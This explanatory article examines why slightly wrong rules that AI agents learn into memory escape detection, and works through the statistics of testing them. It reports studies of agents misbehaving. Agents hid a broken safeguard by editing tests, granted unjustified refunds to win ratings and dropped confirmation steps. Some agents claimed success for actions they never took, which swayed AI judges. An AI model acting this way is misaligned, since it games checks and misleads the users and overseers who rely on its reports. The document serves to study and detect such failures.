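# Why mildly harmful rules learned by AI agents go undetected, and how many episodes it takes to find them

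## How an agent comes to hold a slightly wrong rule

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a code editor or a customer database, and uses the results to continue until it has an answer or stops without one. The language model usually stays the same from one task to the next, so whatever the agent learns is lost when the session ends. Many developers now give the agent a memory, which is a set of files or a database where it records what it has learned and can look it up later.

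Some of what the agent writes there is advice to itself. A *learned rule* is a lesson, heuristic or skill that an agent wrote from its own experience and can retrieve later. The advice is often good, but sometimes it does harm. People notice large harms quickly. They can miss a rule that matters only in a situation that comes up once in a hundred tasks, and that spoils one in ten of those. Such a rule hardly changes the average success rate, no complaint points to it, and it can stay in use for months.

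### The learning loop

An *episode* is one task that the agent handles from start to finish. A test suite, a customer, a reviewer, or sometimes only the agent itself then scores the outcome. The agent, or another model running in the background, reads through the episode and writes a lesson, which goes into the store. When a later task looks similar, the software fetches the lesson and adds it to the text that the model reads before acting. If the lesson changes what the agent does, the outcome of the later task depends partly on the lesson, and the agent may write another lesson from that outcome.

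Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The top line gives the agent's action a, which depends on the current input x, the agent's goals g, and whatever the reading function R retrieves from the memory M for that input. The bottom line gives the next state of the memory, which the writing function U builds from the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's response o, and any score r. Memory therefore affects the agent's actions, which in turn affect what is written to memory. This is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps afterwards.

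In an example from GitHub (2026), the coding assistant Copilot reviews a proposed code change that updates the same version number in three places: the client code, the server code and the documentation. Copilot stores a memory with a subject, a fact ("API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation"), the three file locations as citations, and a reason. When the next session on that codebase starts, the system puts recent memories into the prompt, and the agent checks a memory's cited lines before relying on it.

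Copilot saw three numbers change together once and inferred that they must always match, which is a sound inference here. Most memory systems make the same distinction between what was observed and what was inferred. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent-building service, separates records of single episodes (the situation, the intent, what the agent did and how it went) from "reflections", which a model infers from several episodes. In Du's example, a user corrected the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. Those three corrections are records, while "User prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is a rule, because it also covers dates that nobody has typed yet. A rule can therefore be wrong even when every record behind it is accurate. Du calls the step from records to rules fragile and hard to validate.

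### Agents that keep such memory in 2026

Coding agents are the clearest case. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes for itself by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the notes include build commands, debugging insights and workflow habits, and every new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever comes first. Users can read and edit the files. In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* announced the same default for individual subscribers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature that users must switch on. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that the software waits until a conversation has gone idle, then turns it into local files, which can include "known pitfalls".

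Outside programming, AWS's *Configure built-in strategies* gives the example of a customer support agent whose memory captures "which phrases and actions lead to successful interactions". In May 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of a process it calls dreaming, which reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for patterns across several agents and rewrites their memories. Customers can let it update the memories automatically or approve the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

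These stores have safeguards. To test its citation check, GitHub planted false memories that pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and the agents caught the contradictions in every test case. According to GitHub's documentation, an entry is also deleted after 28 days without use, though the clock may restart whenever Copilot validates the entry and uses it. Both safeguards target false or outdated memories. A rule that the code supports, but that the agent has stated slightly too broadly, can pass the citation check, and it may never expire if it comes up every day.

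The averages also give people little reason to distrust the memory store as a whole, so a mildly harmful rule in it can go unnoticed. In GitHub's trial, real developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not.

### How the condition drops out

A lesson usually holds for the cases it came from. It goes wrong when the agent records the action but not the circumstances that made it right.

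*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case. Acting straight away is right in the original setting, c₀, but everywhere else the agent should check first. A full note stores the pair (act, c₀), while a note that keeps only the gist stores (act, ·), with the setting left blank. An agent that follows the full note to the letter does no harm. With the gist note, it acts straight away everywhere, which is still right in c₀ but harmful elsewhere, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the share of situations that differ from the original one.

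Models often drop the condition. In one experiment, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agents wrote notes about the instruction. A model judged the breadth of each instruction and note on a five-level scale, and rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. The wording may explain some of this, since a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me" invites a broad reading. Agents might overgeneralize less in notes about ordinary technical work.

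In a second experiment on that kind of work, the agent repaired small software projects in which the code was correct and locked but the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right fix. After ten such sessions, the agent's notes often contained a procedure like "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test". Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the locked code had a broken safeguard, such as a function that kept certain records for 0 days instead of 3,650. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem.

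Claude Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of episodes when it had its own notes, in 3% when it had no memory, and in under 1% when it had raw transcripts of the same repair sessions instead of the notes. For this model, then, the harm came from the rule it inferred from the sessions, not from the record of them. But transcripts alone raised the rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 from 11% to 45%, so an agent can also overgeneralize while reading an accurate record.

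These effects are very large compared with those of a rule that goes undetected for months, partly because every test task lay outside the scope of the original lesson. In ordinary use, most tasks may fall inside that scope, or outside it without doing damage, so the same omission would do very little harm on average.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives a milder example. An agent in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for simple science tasks, noted that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. This is true for boiling, but it points the agent to the wrong equipment when the task is to freeze something.

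In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a free-form lesson after each episode. They then compared its scores with and without the lesson on several groups of tasks, including the kind the lesson was meant for and tasks that only looked similar. Many lessons raised scores on the intended tasks but lowered them on the similar-looking ones, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Narrowing the conditions afterwards fixed many of the harmful lessons. The study was exploratory, but its results are consistent with the idea that a bad rule is a good rule with a missing condition. They also suggest that such rules last because deleting one means losing its benefit on the intended tasks.

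### The refund rule

Sometimes the score itself leads an agent to a wrong rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unjustified refund and the customer gave a high rating. From this the agent learned the heuristic that refunds go with high ratings. The paper's opening illustration shows the result of such a heuristic, with a service agent offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them.

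The missing condition is that the company should owe the refund. Customer ratings don't show whether it does. Customers like refunds, so a manager who watched only the ratings would think the agent was improving. The AWS support agent described above could pick up the same habit if its developer counted a happy customer as a successful interaction. Collecting more ratings would not expose the rule, because they don't measure the harm it does.

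### An invented example, with numbers

Suppose instead that the score is sound and the rule only makes the agent fail slightly more often. The following example and its numbers are invented. A software-maintenance agent handles 1,000 episodes a day. In each one it takes a reported problem, changes the code, runs the automated tests, and either merges the change into the main codebase or holds it back. It succeeds in 80% of episodes.

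Several times the agent saw a test fail, reran it and saw it pass, and the change turned out to be fine. So it wrote a rule that if a test fails once and then passes, the test is unreliable and the change can be accepted.

Many programmers would agree with that rule. Tests that both pass and fail on identical code are common and are known as flaky tests. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes rerunning a failed test as the usual practice. If the test then passes on the same version, the developer can ignore the failure. The agent's rule leaves out the condition that the change itself must not have caused the failure. A change can introduce a fault that appears only some of the time, such as when two processes finish in an unlucky order, and this also produces one failure and one pass. Reruns are a weak way to tell the two cases apart. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering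 Test Failures* (2023), a study of the Chromium browser project, notes that no number of reruns can guarantee that a test is not flaky.

A rule *fires* when the agent retrieves it and it changes what the agent does. The rule's *trigger* is the kind of situation in which this happens. A rule can be in the prompt of every session, like the notes in Claude Code's index file, and still fire rarely. The *trigger rate*, q, is the share of all episodes in which the rule fires. In the example, q is 1%, or ten episodes a day.

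The *effect when it fires*, d, is how much the rule lowers the chance of success in the episodes where it fires. In these ten episodes, the agent would succeed 80% of the time without the rule and 70% with it, so d is 10 percentage points. Comparing them with the other 990 episodes would be misleading, because episodes with odd test results may be harder even without the rule.

Multiplying q by d gives the *diluted effect*, the change in the average success rate over all episodes:

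1% × 10 percentage points = 0.1 percentage points

The overall success rate drops from 80% to 79.9%, or from 800 successes on an average day to 799. A rule that fired in 10% of episodes and lowered the success rate in those episodes by one percentage point would have the same overall effect, so the average alone cannot show which kind of rule caused the drop.

Suppose the team relies on *outcome monitoring*, watching success rates, complaints or similar results in normal use without intervening. The team investigates any day with fewer than 780 successes. If episodes succeed or fail independently, an agent without the rule falls below that line by chance on about 5% of days. That 5% is the *false alarm rate*, the chance of finding an effect when there is none. An agent with the rule falls below the line on about 6% of days. That 6% is the test's *statistical power*, the chance of detecting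 an effect of a stated size when it exists, and the usual target is 80%. Raising the line to 790 increases the power to about 23% and the false alarm rate to about 20%.

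## Calculating how many episodes are needed

In the invented example, one day of traffic is too little to show the harm. The rule reduces the maintenance agent's successes by one a day, while chance typically moves the daily count by about 13 in either direction. More days help because the losses add up steadily while the random ups and downs partly cancel. After 100 days, the agent has lost 100 successes to the rule, and the typical random swing in the total has grown only to about 126. With enough episodes the loss stands out from chance, and a standard formula gives the number needed.

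### The formula

Suppose a team splits incoming episodes at random into two groups of n episodes each. In one group the agent can retrieve the rule, and in the other it can't. Each episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single score (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). At 80% success that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's adds the two variances together:

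variance of the difference = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the difference that the team observes and the true one.

Two requirements then fix n. To hold false alarms to 5%, the team reports an effect only when the observed difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction. To get 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because a bell-shaped result lands no further than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. So the true difference must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

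n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded 2.80, and it depends only on how much error the team will accept. It becomes 10.5 if the team wants 90% power, or 6.2 if the team looks only for harm and ignores improvements. Neither choice changes the number of episodes by much more than a third.

The variances matter more. They are largest at a success rate of 50% and shrink towards zero as an outcome becomes very rare or nearly certain, so a change of half a percentage point is much easier to detect in a rare outcome than in a common one.

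The number of episodes needed usually depends most on the size of the difference to be detected, which is squared in the formula's denominator. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many episodes, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

When the two rates are close, their variances are almost equal and the formula reduces to a rule of thumb, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance in either group and δ is the difference between the rates. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check a claim about web design. An earlier study of 919 visits had reported that rounded buttons raised the click rate by 55%. Detecting a 2% relative change would take over 516,000 users per group by the rule of thumb. Three new experiments, with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each, found increases between 0.16% and 0.73%, none of them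 statistically significant.

As that case shows, a small test usually misses a small effect. When it does detect one, the estimate is usually far too large, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. A team that tests its agent's rules on a few hundred ordinary episodes should expect both problems.

### Three ways to test the same rule

Take the invented rule, with q at 1% and d at 10 points. If the team watches all episodes, it compares 80% with 79.9%. The variances are 0.1600 and 0.1606, and the squared difference is 0.001², or one millionth:

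7.85 × 0.3206 / 0.000001 ≈ 2.5 million episodes per group

At 1,000 episodes a day, that is nearly seven years of traffic for each group, or about 14 years if the two groups split the traffic. The group with the rule would have about 2,500 fewer successes by the end. If the team already knew that the agent succeeds in exactly 80% of episodes without the rule, it could drop the comparison group, but it would still need about 1.26 million episodes, or three and a half years. Hardly any team keeps the same model, tools and mix of work for that long, so in practice almost none could finish the test.

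The team can do far better by comparing only the episodes where the rule fires with the episodes in the other group where it would have fired. Now the success rates are 70% and 80%, the variances are 0.21 and 0.16, and the squared difference is 0.01:

7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290 firings per group

Since the rule fires once in a hundred episodes, each group needs 29,000 episodes to reach 290 firings. With ten firings a day split evenly between the groups, the test takes 58 days, and about 29 successes are lost in that time.

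A third option is to write *constructed scenarios*, test cases designed to trigger the rule. The comparison is still 70% against 80%, so the team needs about 290 scenarios per group, but it doesn't have to wait for real cases to occur. The agent handles more than the required 580 runs in an ordinary day. This only works if the scenarios are about as hard as the real cases and the rule does as much damage in them. Running both versions of the agent on the same scenarios can further reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty between scenarios then largely cancel out.

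The three costs follow a simple pattern, leaving aside small changes in the variances:

episodes, watching everything ∝ 1/(qd)²

episodes of traffic, comparing firings ∝ 1/(qd²)

scenarios, making the rule fire ∝ 1/d²

If a rule fires a tenth as often, the team needs a hundred times as many episodes to detect it by watching everything, because the measured effect is a tenth as large and the number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of that effect. Comparing firings takes ten times as many episodes, because the team only has to wait longer for the rule to fire. With scenarios that make the rule fire, the number of episodes stays the same because it doesn't depend on the trigger rate.

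The table gives the number of episodes needed per group for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time without the rule. The row where q is 1% and d is 10 points is the invented example.

| Trigger rate (q) | Effect when it fires (d) | Diluted effect | Watching all episodes | Traffic for comparing firings | Constructed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 2 points | 6,500 | 790 | 79 |
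| 10% | 10 points | 1 point | 26,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 10% | 5 points | 0.5 points | 100,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 20 points | 0.2 points | 630,000 | 7,900 | 79 |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.1 points | 2.5 million | 29,000 | 290 |
| 1% | 5 points | 0.05 points | 10 million | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 20 points | 0.02 points | 63 million | 79,000 | 79 |
| 0.1% | 10 points | 0.01 points | 250 million | 290,000 | 290 |
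| 0.1% | 5 points | 0.005 points | 1 billion | 1.1 million | 1,100 |

None of this helps much with a rule that fires often but does little harm each time. If the trigger rate is 10% and the effect is one point, monitoring all episodes again requires 2.5 million per group. Comparing only the episodes where the rule fires still requires about 256,000 episodes of traffic, and deliberately triggering it requires about 25,600 scenarios. Isolating the firings helps most when a rule fires rarely but does serious harm when it does.

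### The same problem in web experiments

People who run website experiments worked through this arithmetic long before agents wrote their own rules. *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) gives the example of a hypothetical shop where 5% of visitors buy something. The shop changes its checkout page and wants a 90% chance of detecting a 5% relative change in purchases. If it analyses every visitor, it needs just under 500,000. But only a tenth of visitors start checkout, and half of those buy. If it analyses only the visitors who start checkout, it needs 25,600 of them, which means 256,000 visitors to the site.

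That saves only about half, although the trigger rate is 10% and the pattern above would suggest a tenfold saving. The saving is smaller because visitors who never reach the checkout all buy nothing, so they dilute the effect but add almost no randomness. In the invented example, by contrast, the 990 daily episodes where the rule doesn't fire succeed and fail at the usual rate. They add plenty of noise, so leaving them out cuts the required traffic by a factor of about 87. The full saving depends on the episodes left out being about as noisy as the ones where the rule fires.

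Web experimenters call the method *triggered analysis*. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the usual formula for the overall effect, which multiplies the effect on the users who triggered the feature by their share of all users, just as we multiply q by d. Their team at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where some features fire on less than 0.1% of traffic, required a triggered analysis for any feature that reached less than 20%. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) still described the benefit of triggered analysis as a common intuition that earlier work had not discussed in depth. The method now has its own chapter, *Triggering for Improved Sensitivity*, in the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

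Multiplying q by d can give the wrong answer if a company first averages over each user's sessions and then over users. Deng and Hu show this with two users, one who triggers a time-saving feature in half of their sessions and another who triggers it in a tenth. The true average saving is 26 milliseconds, but the multiplication gives 18. In the invented example every episode counts equally, so the multiplication is exact. A team that averages success by customer would have to redo the calculation.

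Triggered analysis also needs a record of when the feature would have fired in the group that doesn't have it. This is fairly easy for a search feature, since the software can check whether a query meets the condition without showing the result. It is harder for a learned rule because, although the software can log that it would have retrieved the rule, the agent might have done the same thing anyway, in which case the rule would not have fired.

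An imperfect filter still helps a lot. Suppose the invented team logs every episode in which a test fails once and then passes. Say these make up 2% of episodes, and in half of them the agent would accept the change with or without the rule. The effect across the logged episodes is then 5 points instead of 10, and the team needs about 1,090 of them per group, or 55,000 episodes of traffic. That is nearly twice the traffic needed with a perfect filter but far below the 2.5 million episodes needed with no filter. If a filter catches every episode in which the rule fires and lets through a share w of all episodes, the traffic needed is roughly proportional to w/(qd)². With no filter w is 1, and with a perfect filter it equals q.

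Large advertisers can fail to detect a profitable campaign when they can't isolate the customers it affected. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments, mostly with large American retailers. A typical campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to return 25% on its cost, but sales per person had a standard deviation of $75. A test on 200,000 people would miss such a campaign 74% of the time. According to the published version, Lewis and Rao (2015), an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks.

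The effect of that ad campaign is 0.47% of the standard deviation. The invented rule's effect on the overall success rate is 0.1 points, which is 0.25% of the standard deviation of 40 points. Relative to the standard deviation, the rule's effect is therefore about half the size of one that experienced advertisers struggle to measure.

Lewis and Rao also explain why a large amount of existing data can't replace random groups. They describe an ad so cheap that it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the advertiser shows it to people who were already 10% more likely to buy, that prior difference is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. An agent's developer faces the same problem when comparing success rates before and after a rule appeared. Suppose a quarter of the agent's tasks are hard and succeed half the time, while the rest succeed 90% of the time. If the hard share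 rises from 25% to 25.25%, the average success rate falls by 0.1 points, as much as the invented rule lowers it. More episodes would measure the total change more precisely, but would not separate the rule's effect from the effect of harder tasks.

### Seeing it, recognising it and proving harm

A team may only want to observe the rule firing once, which takes far fewer episodes than proof does. If the rule fires in 1% of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes contain no firing is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. The invented agent completes 299 episodes in about seven hours.

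Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 for a different purpose: the number of test prompts that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer from a model that produces them 1% of the time. (If 299 episodes contain no firing, the rule may still exist and simply fire less often than that.)

But a firing doesn't look like a mistake, since many programmers would have merged the change too. Of the ten firings on an average day, seven end in success and three in failure. Two of those three episodes would have failed even without the rule, assuming the rule never turns a failure into a success. So the rule causes an average of one failure per thousand episodes, and the team needs 2,995 episodes, about three days of traffic, for a 95% chance of logging at least one failure caused by the rule.

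A reviewer then has to tell that failure apart from the ordinary ones around it, which means finding an intermittent fault and connecting it to a test result that the agent dismissed. A reviewer who manages this half the time needs about 5,990 episodes, and wrong or late scores increase that number. This is still a small number of episodes, but reviewing them takes a lot of attention because nothing marks the right failure in advance.

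A recognised mistake proves that the rule can do harm, but not that it lowers the success rate. The same rule may help in other episodes by stopping the agent from holding back good changes because of a test that really is unreliable. Tang and colleagues found this mixture of harm and benefit in many of the lessons they tested. To show that the losses outweigh the gains, the team needs the 290 firings per group, or 58,000 episodes in all.

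How many episodes the team needs depends on what it plans to do with the rule. One well-understood mistake may be enough to justify adding a missing condition, since the condition makes sense whatever the rule's average effect. Deleting a rule that also does some good is a harder decision, and the measured effect matters more.

### Why related episodes count for less

All of these numbers are correct only if episodes are independent, and real ones often aren't. One unreliable test in one busy codebase could trigger the invented rule every day for weeks. The team would learn mostly about that test from those episodes, and little about how the rule works elsewhere. Web experiments have the same problem with repeat visitors. An experimenter who assigns people to groups but counts visits wrongly treats several visits by one person as independent evidence. Kohavi and colleagues point out this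 problem in the study of rounded buttons.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of episodes in a cluster, such as one codebase or one scenario template, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent episodes. With ρ at 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for ten prompts per family and 3.4 for 25. In the second case, the effective size of the test set is only about 29% of its actual size.

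Suppose the invented team writes 29 scenario templates and makes ten variants of each. With ρ at 0.1, its 290 scenarios provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and it would need about 550 scenarios to reach its target power. If all ten variants of a template always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one scenario. The full reduction applies when all variants of a template are in the same group. Splitting each template's variants across both groups removes part of the reduction, because both groups then face the same easy and hard templates.

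Trials are easy to miscount. Kaur gives the example of a safety test that Anthropic reported for Claude 2. The test used 328 prompts with five responses to each, or 1,640 responses in total, and four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of those four prompts, the attack worked in about half of the model's responses, so responses to the same prompt clearly resembled each other. Treating all 1,640 responses as independent trials would therefore overstate the evidence.

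Repeating a single scenario is somewhat useful because agents' behavior varies between runs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes one configuration outscoring another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 difference on a single task. When Jarmak ran all five tasks three times per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Repeating the tasks revealed a lucky result, but it couldn't show what would happen on a sixth task. Similarly, running one scenario more times gives a more precise estimate of a learned rule's effect in that scenario, but testing whether the effect is general requires more scenarios.

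### Checking the formula against published tests

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the best measurements of how much agents vary from run to run. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent has solved each one. It combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two randomness settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 episodes.

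Within each combination, the best and worst of ten runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting randomness to zero didn't eliminate the variation, because small differences remain in how the hardware schedules and rounds its calculations. In one case, two runs of the same agent produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased the next thought differently. One run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

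The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at this level of noise, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a developer needs 36 runs per agent to detect a one-point change and 9 to detect a two-point change. The formula above gives 7.85 × (1.5² + 1.5²) / 1² = 35.3 runs for a one-point change and 8.8 for a two-point change, which round up to the same numbers. Since each run covers 500 problems, detecting a one-point change takes 18,000 episodes per agent.

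That is fewer than the formula gives for a fresh set of problems each time. For an agent that solves about 34% of problems, the score on 500 fresh problems would vary by about 2.1 points from run to run. The measured variation for one such agent, tested repeatedly on the same 500 problems, was 1.5 points. Reusing the same problems removes the luck of drawing an easy or hard set, but the result then applies only to those 500.

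Detecting a drop of 0.1 points, like the one in the invented example, would take about 3,500 runs per version at the median noise level, or nearly 1.8 million episodes. If the rule fired in 1% of the problems, it would fire in five of them. Repeatedly running only those five would take far fewer episodes, but it would test the rule in only five situations.

In Kaur's example of a rare outcome, a tester needs 3,679 prompts per group to detect that a model's rate of harmful answers has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, if testing only for a decrease. Testing for a change in either direction takes 4,670, which is exactly what the formula gives. Near an 80% success rate, detecting the same half-point difference takes about 100,000 episodes per group, more than twenty times as many, because success at that rate varies much more between episodes than a rare outcome does. A team is therefore more likely to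 notice a change if it can count one specific, rare kind of failure than if it counts all failures together.

Some tests of bad memory are very small compared with these numbers. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) used AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. They had GPT-5.5 write matched pairs of skills for it, one correct and one deliberately wrong. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted the same 30 tasks in each condition. It succeeded in 23% with no skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the wrong ones.

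With 30 tasks, a three-point difference is about one task, so it doesn't show that wrong skills do little harm. If the true rates were 23% and 20%, a test with 30 independent tasks per group would detect the difference about 6% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,940 tasks per group. Even the 17-point gain from the correct skills would take about 113 per group to detect that reliably.

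All three conditions used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could detect smaller differences, but Wang and colleagues report only the totals. If the conditions are treated as separate groups of 30, the wrong skills would have had to lower the success rate from 23% to roughly 1% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

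## How noisy and late outcomes hide the harm

The calculations so far assume that every episode gets a correct score as soon as it ends. In practice, a score can be wrong, arrive months later, or never be recorded.

### Random scoring errors

Many teams have a language model read the record of an episode and decide whether the agent succeeded. Such a *judge* makes two kinds of mistake, since it can reject a success or pass a failure. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true successes that it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of true failures that it recognises. If the true success rate is θ, the judge reports:

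measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the successes it recognises and the second counts the failures it passes. Collecting the terms in θ gives:

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that raw judge scores are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. In a comparison of two groups, the factor in front of θ matters more, because it shrinks any difference between them.

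Suppose the invented team's judge recognises 90% of successes and 85% of failures. The factor is 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75, and the constant is 0.15. An agent without the rule succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.75 × 80% + 15% = 75%. With the rule it succeeds 79.9% of the time and scores 74.925%. The constant cancels when the team subtracts one from the other, but the difference has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.075 points. In the sample-size formula:

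variances: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and 0.74925 × 0.25075 ≈ 0.1879

squared difference: 0.00075² = 0.0000005625

7.85 × 0.3754 / 0.0000005625 ≈ 5.2 million episodes per group

With perfect scores, the team needed 2.5 million episodes. Most of the increase comes from the smaller difference, which multiplies the number needed by 1/0.75², or 1.78. The rest comes from the variance, which is larger at 75% than at 80%. If the team compares only the episodes where the rule fires, the difference is 67.5% against 75%, and it needs about 570 firings per group instead of 290, which takes 114 days instead of 58.

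Dividing the measured difference by 0.75 recovers the true difference, but it doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed, because it magnifies the noise by the same factor.

Real judges are often worse than this one. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three judges of web-browsing agents with human labels on 140 episodes. They tested two existing judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier, which writes success criteria for the task and then looks for screenshots relevant to each one. The last two columns below apply the formulas above to each judge's error rates, for a team that watches all episodes to detect the invented rule.

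| Judge | Failures it passes | Successes it rejects | Factor | Episodes per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scoring | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.5 million |
| Invented judge | 15% | 10% | 0.75 | 5.2 million |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 8.7 million |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 18 million |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 19 million |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 28 million |
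| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 34 million |

The error rates are uncertain with 140 episodes, so the last column is approximate. Still, putting a newer model into the two older judges mostly reduced one type of error and increased the other. WebJudge passed fewer failures with GPT-5.2, but it rejected so many successes that its factor fell.

Some judges do better. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the judge passed no task that people had marked as failed, and it rejected 5 of the 20 they had marked as passed, which gives a factor of 0.75. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people confirmed 475 of the 480 episodes that the judge had accepted as full successes, and found 25 full successes among 480 that it had rejected.

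### Scoring errors that the rule causes

The factor is the same in both groups only if the judge errs equally often in both. A learned rule can make the error rates differ by changing what a failure looks like. Whenever the agent follows the invented rule, the episode ends with a passing test, which the agent can truthfully report. A judge that relies on that report will accept more of the bad changes.

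Suppose that where the rule fires, the judge still recognises 90% of successes but only half of the failures:

without the rule: 0.90 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 75%

with the rule: 0.90 × 70% + 0.50 × 30% = 78%

Measured success rises by three points while true success falls by ten. More data makes the team more likely to be misled. After about 3,100 firings per group, it would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of the rule. A more accurate judge could still hide the harm. If it passed 40% of the failures where the rule fires, both groups would score 75%.

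There is good evidence that confident language sways AI judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from cases where the agent announced an action that never happened. It used 9,876 recorded episodes from tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation with a database that shows what the agent did. Across five judge models and several prompts, the best result was 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They gave higher completion scores to episodes with phrases like "successfully", whether or not the action had taken place. All five judges were 2024 and 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

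Human ratings can have the same fault, as the refund heuristic showed. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who rewarded risky shortcuts and gave lower ratings to safe answers that had some downside for them. On 83 workflow tasks with some misleading memories already stored, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 94% of cases by the third round with this feedback and in 84% without it.

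In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case in real data where a judge reversed the sign of the difference between two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge's factor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

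The standard correction solves the scoring formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, a team needs a *calibration set*, a sample of episodes that have both the judge's score and a trusted score. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such episodes narrow the estimated success rate to an interval ten percentage points wide.

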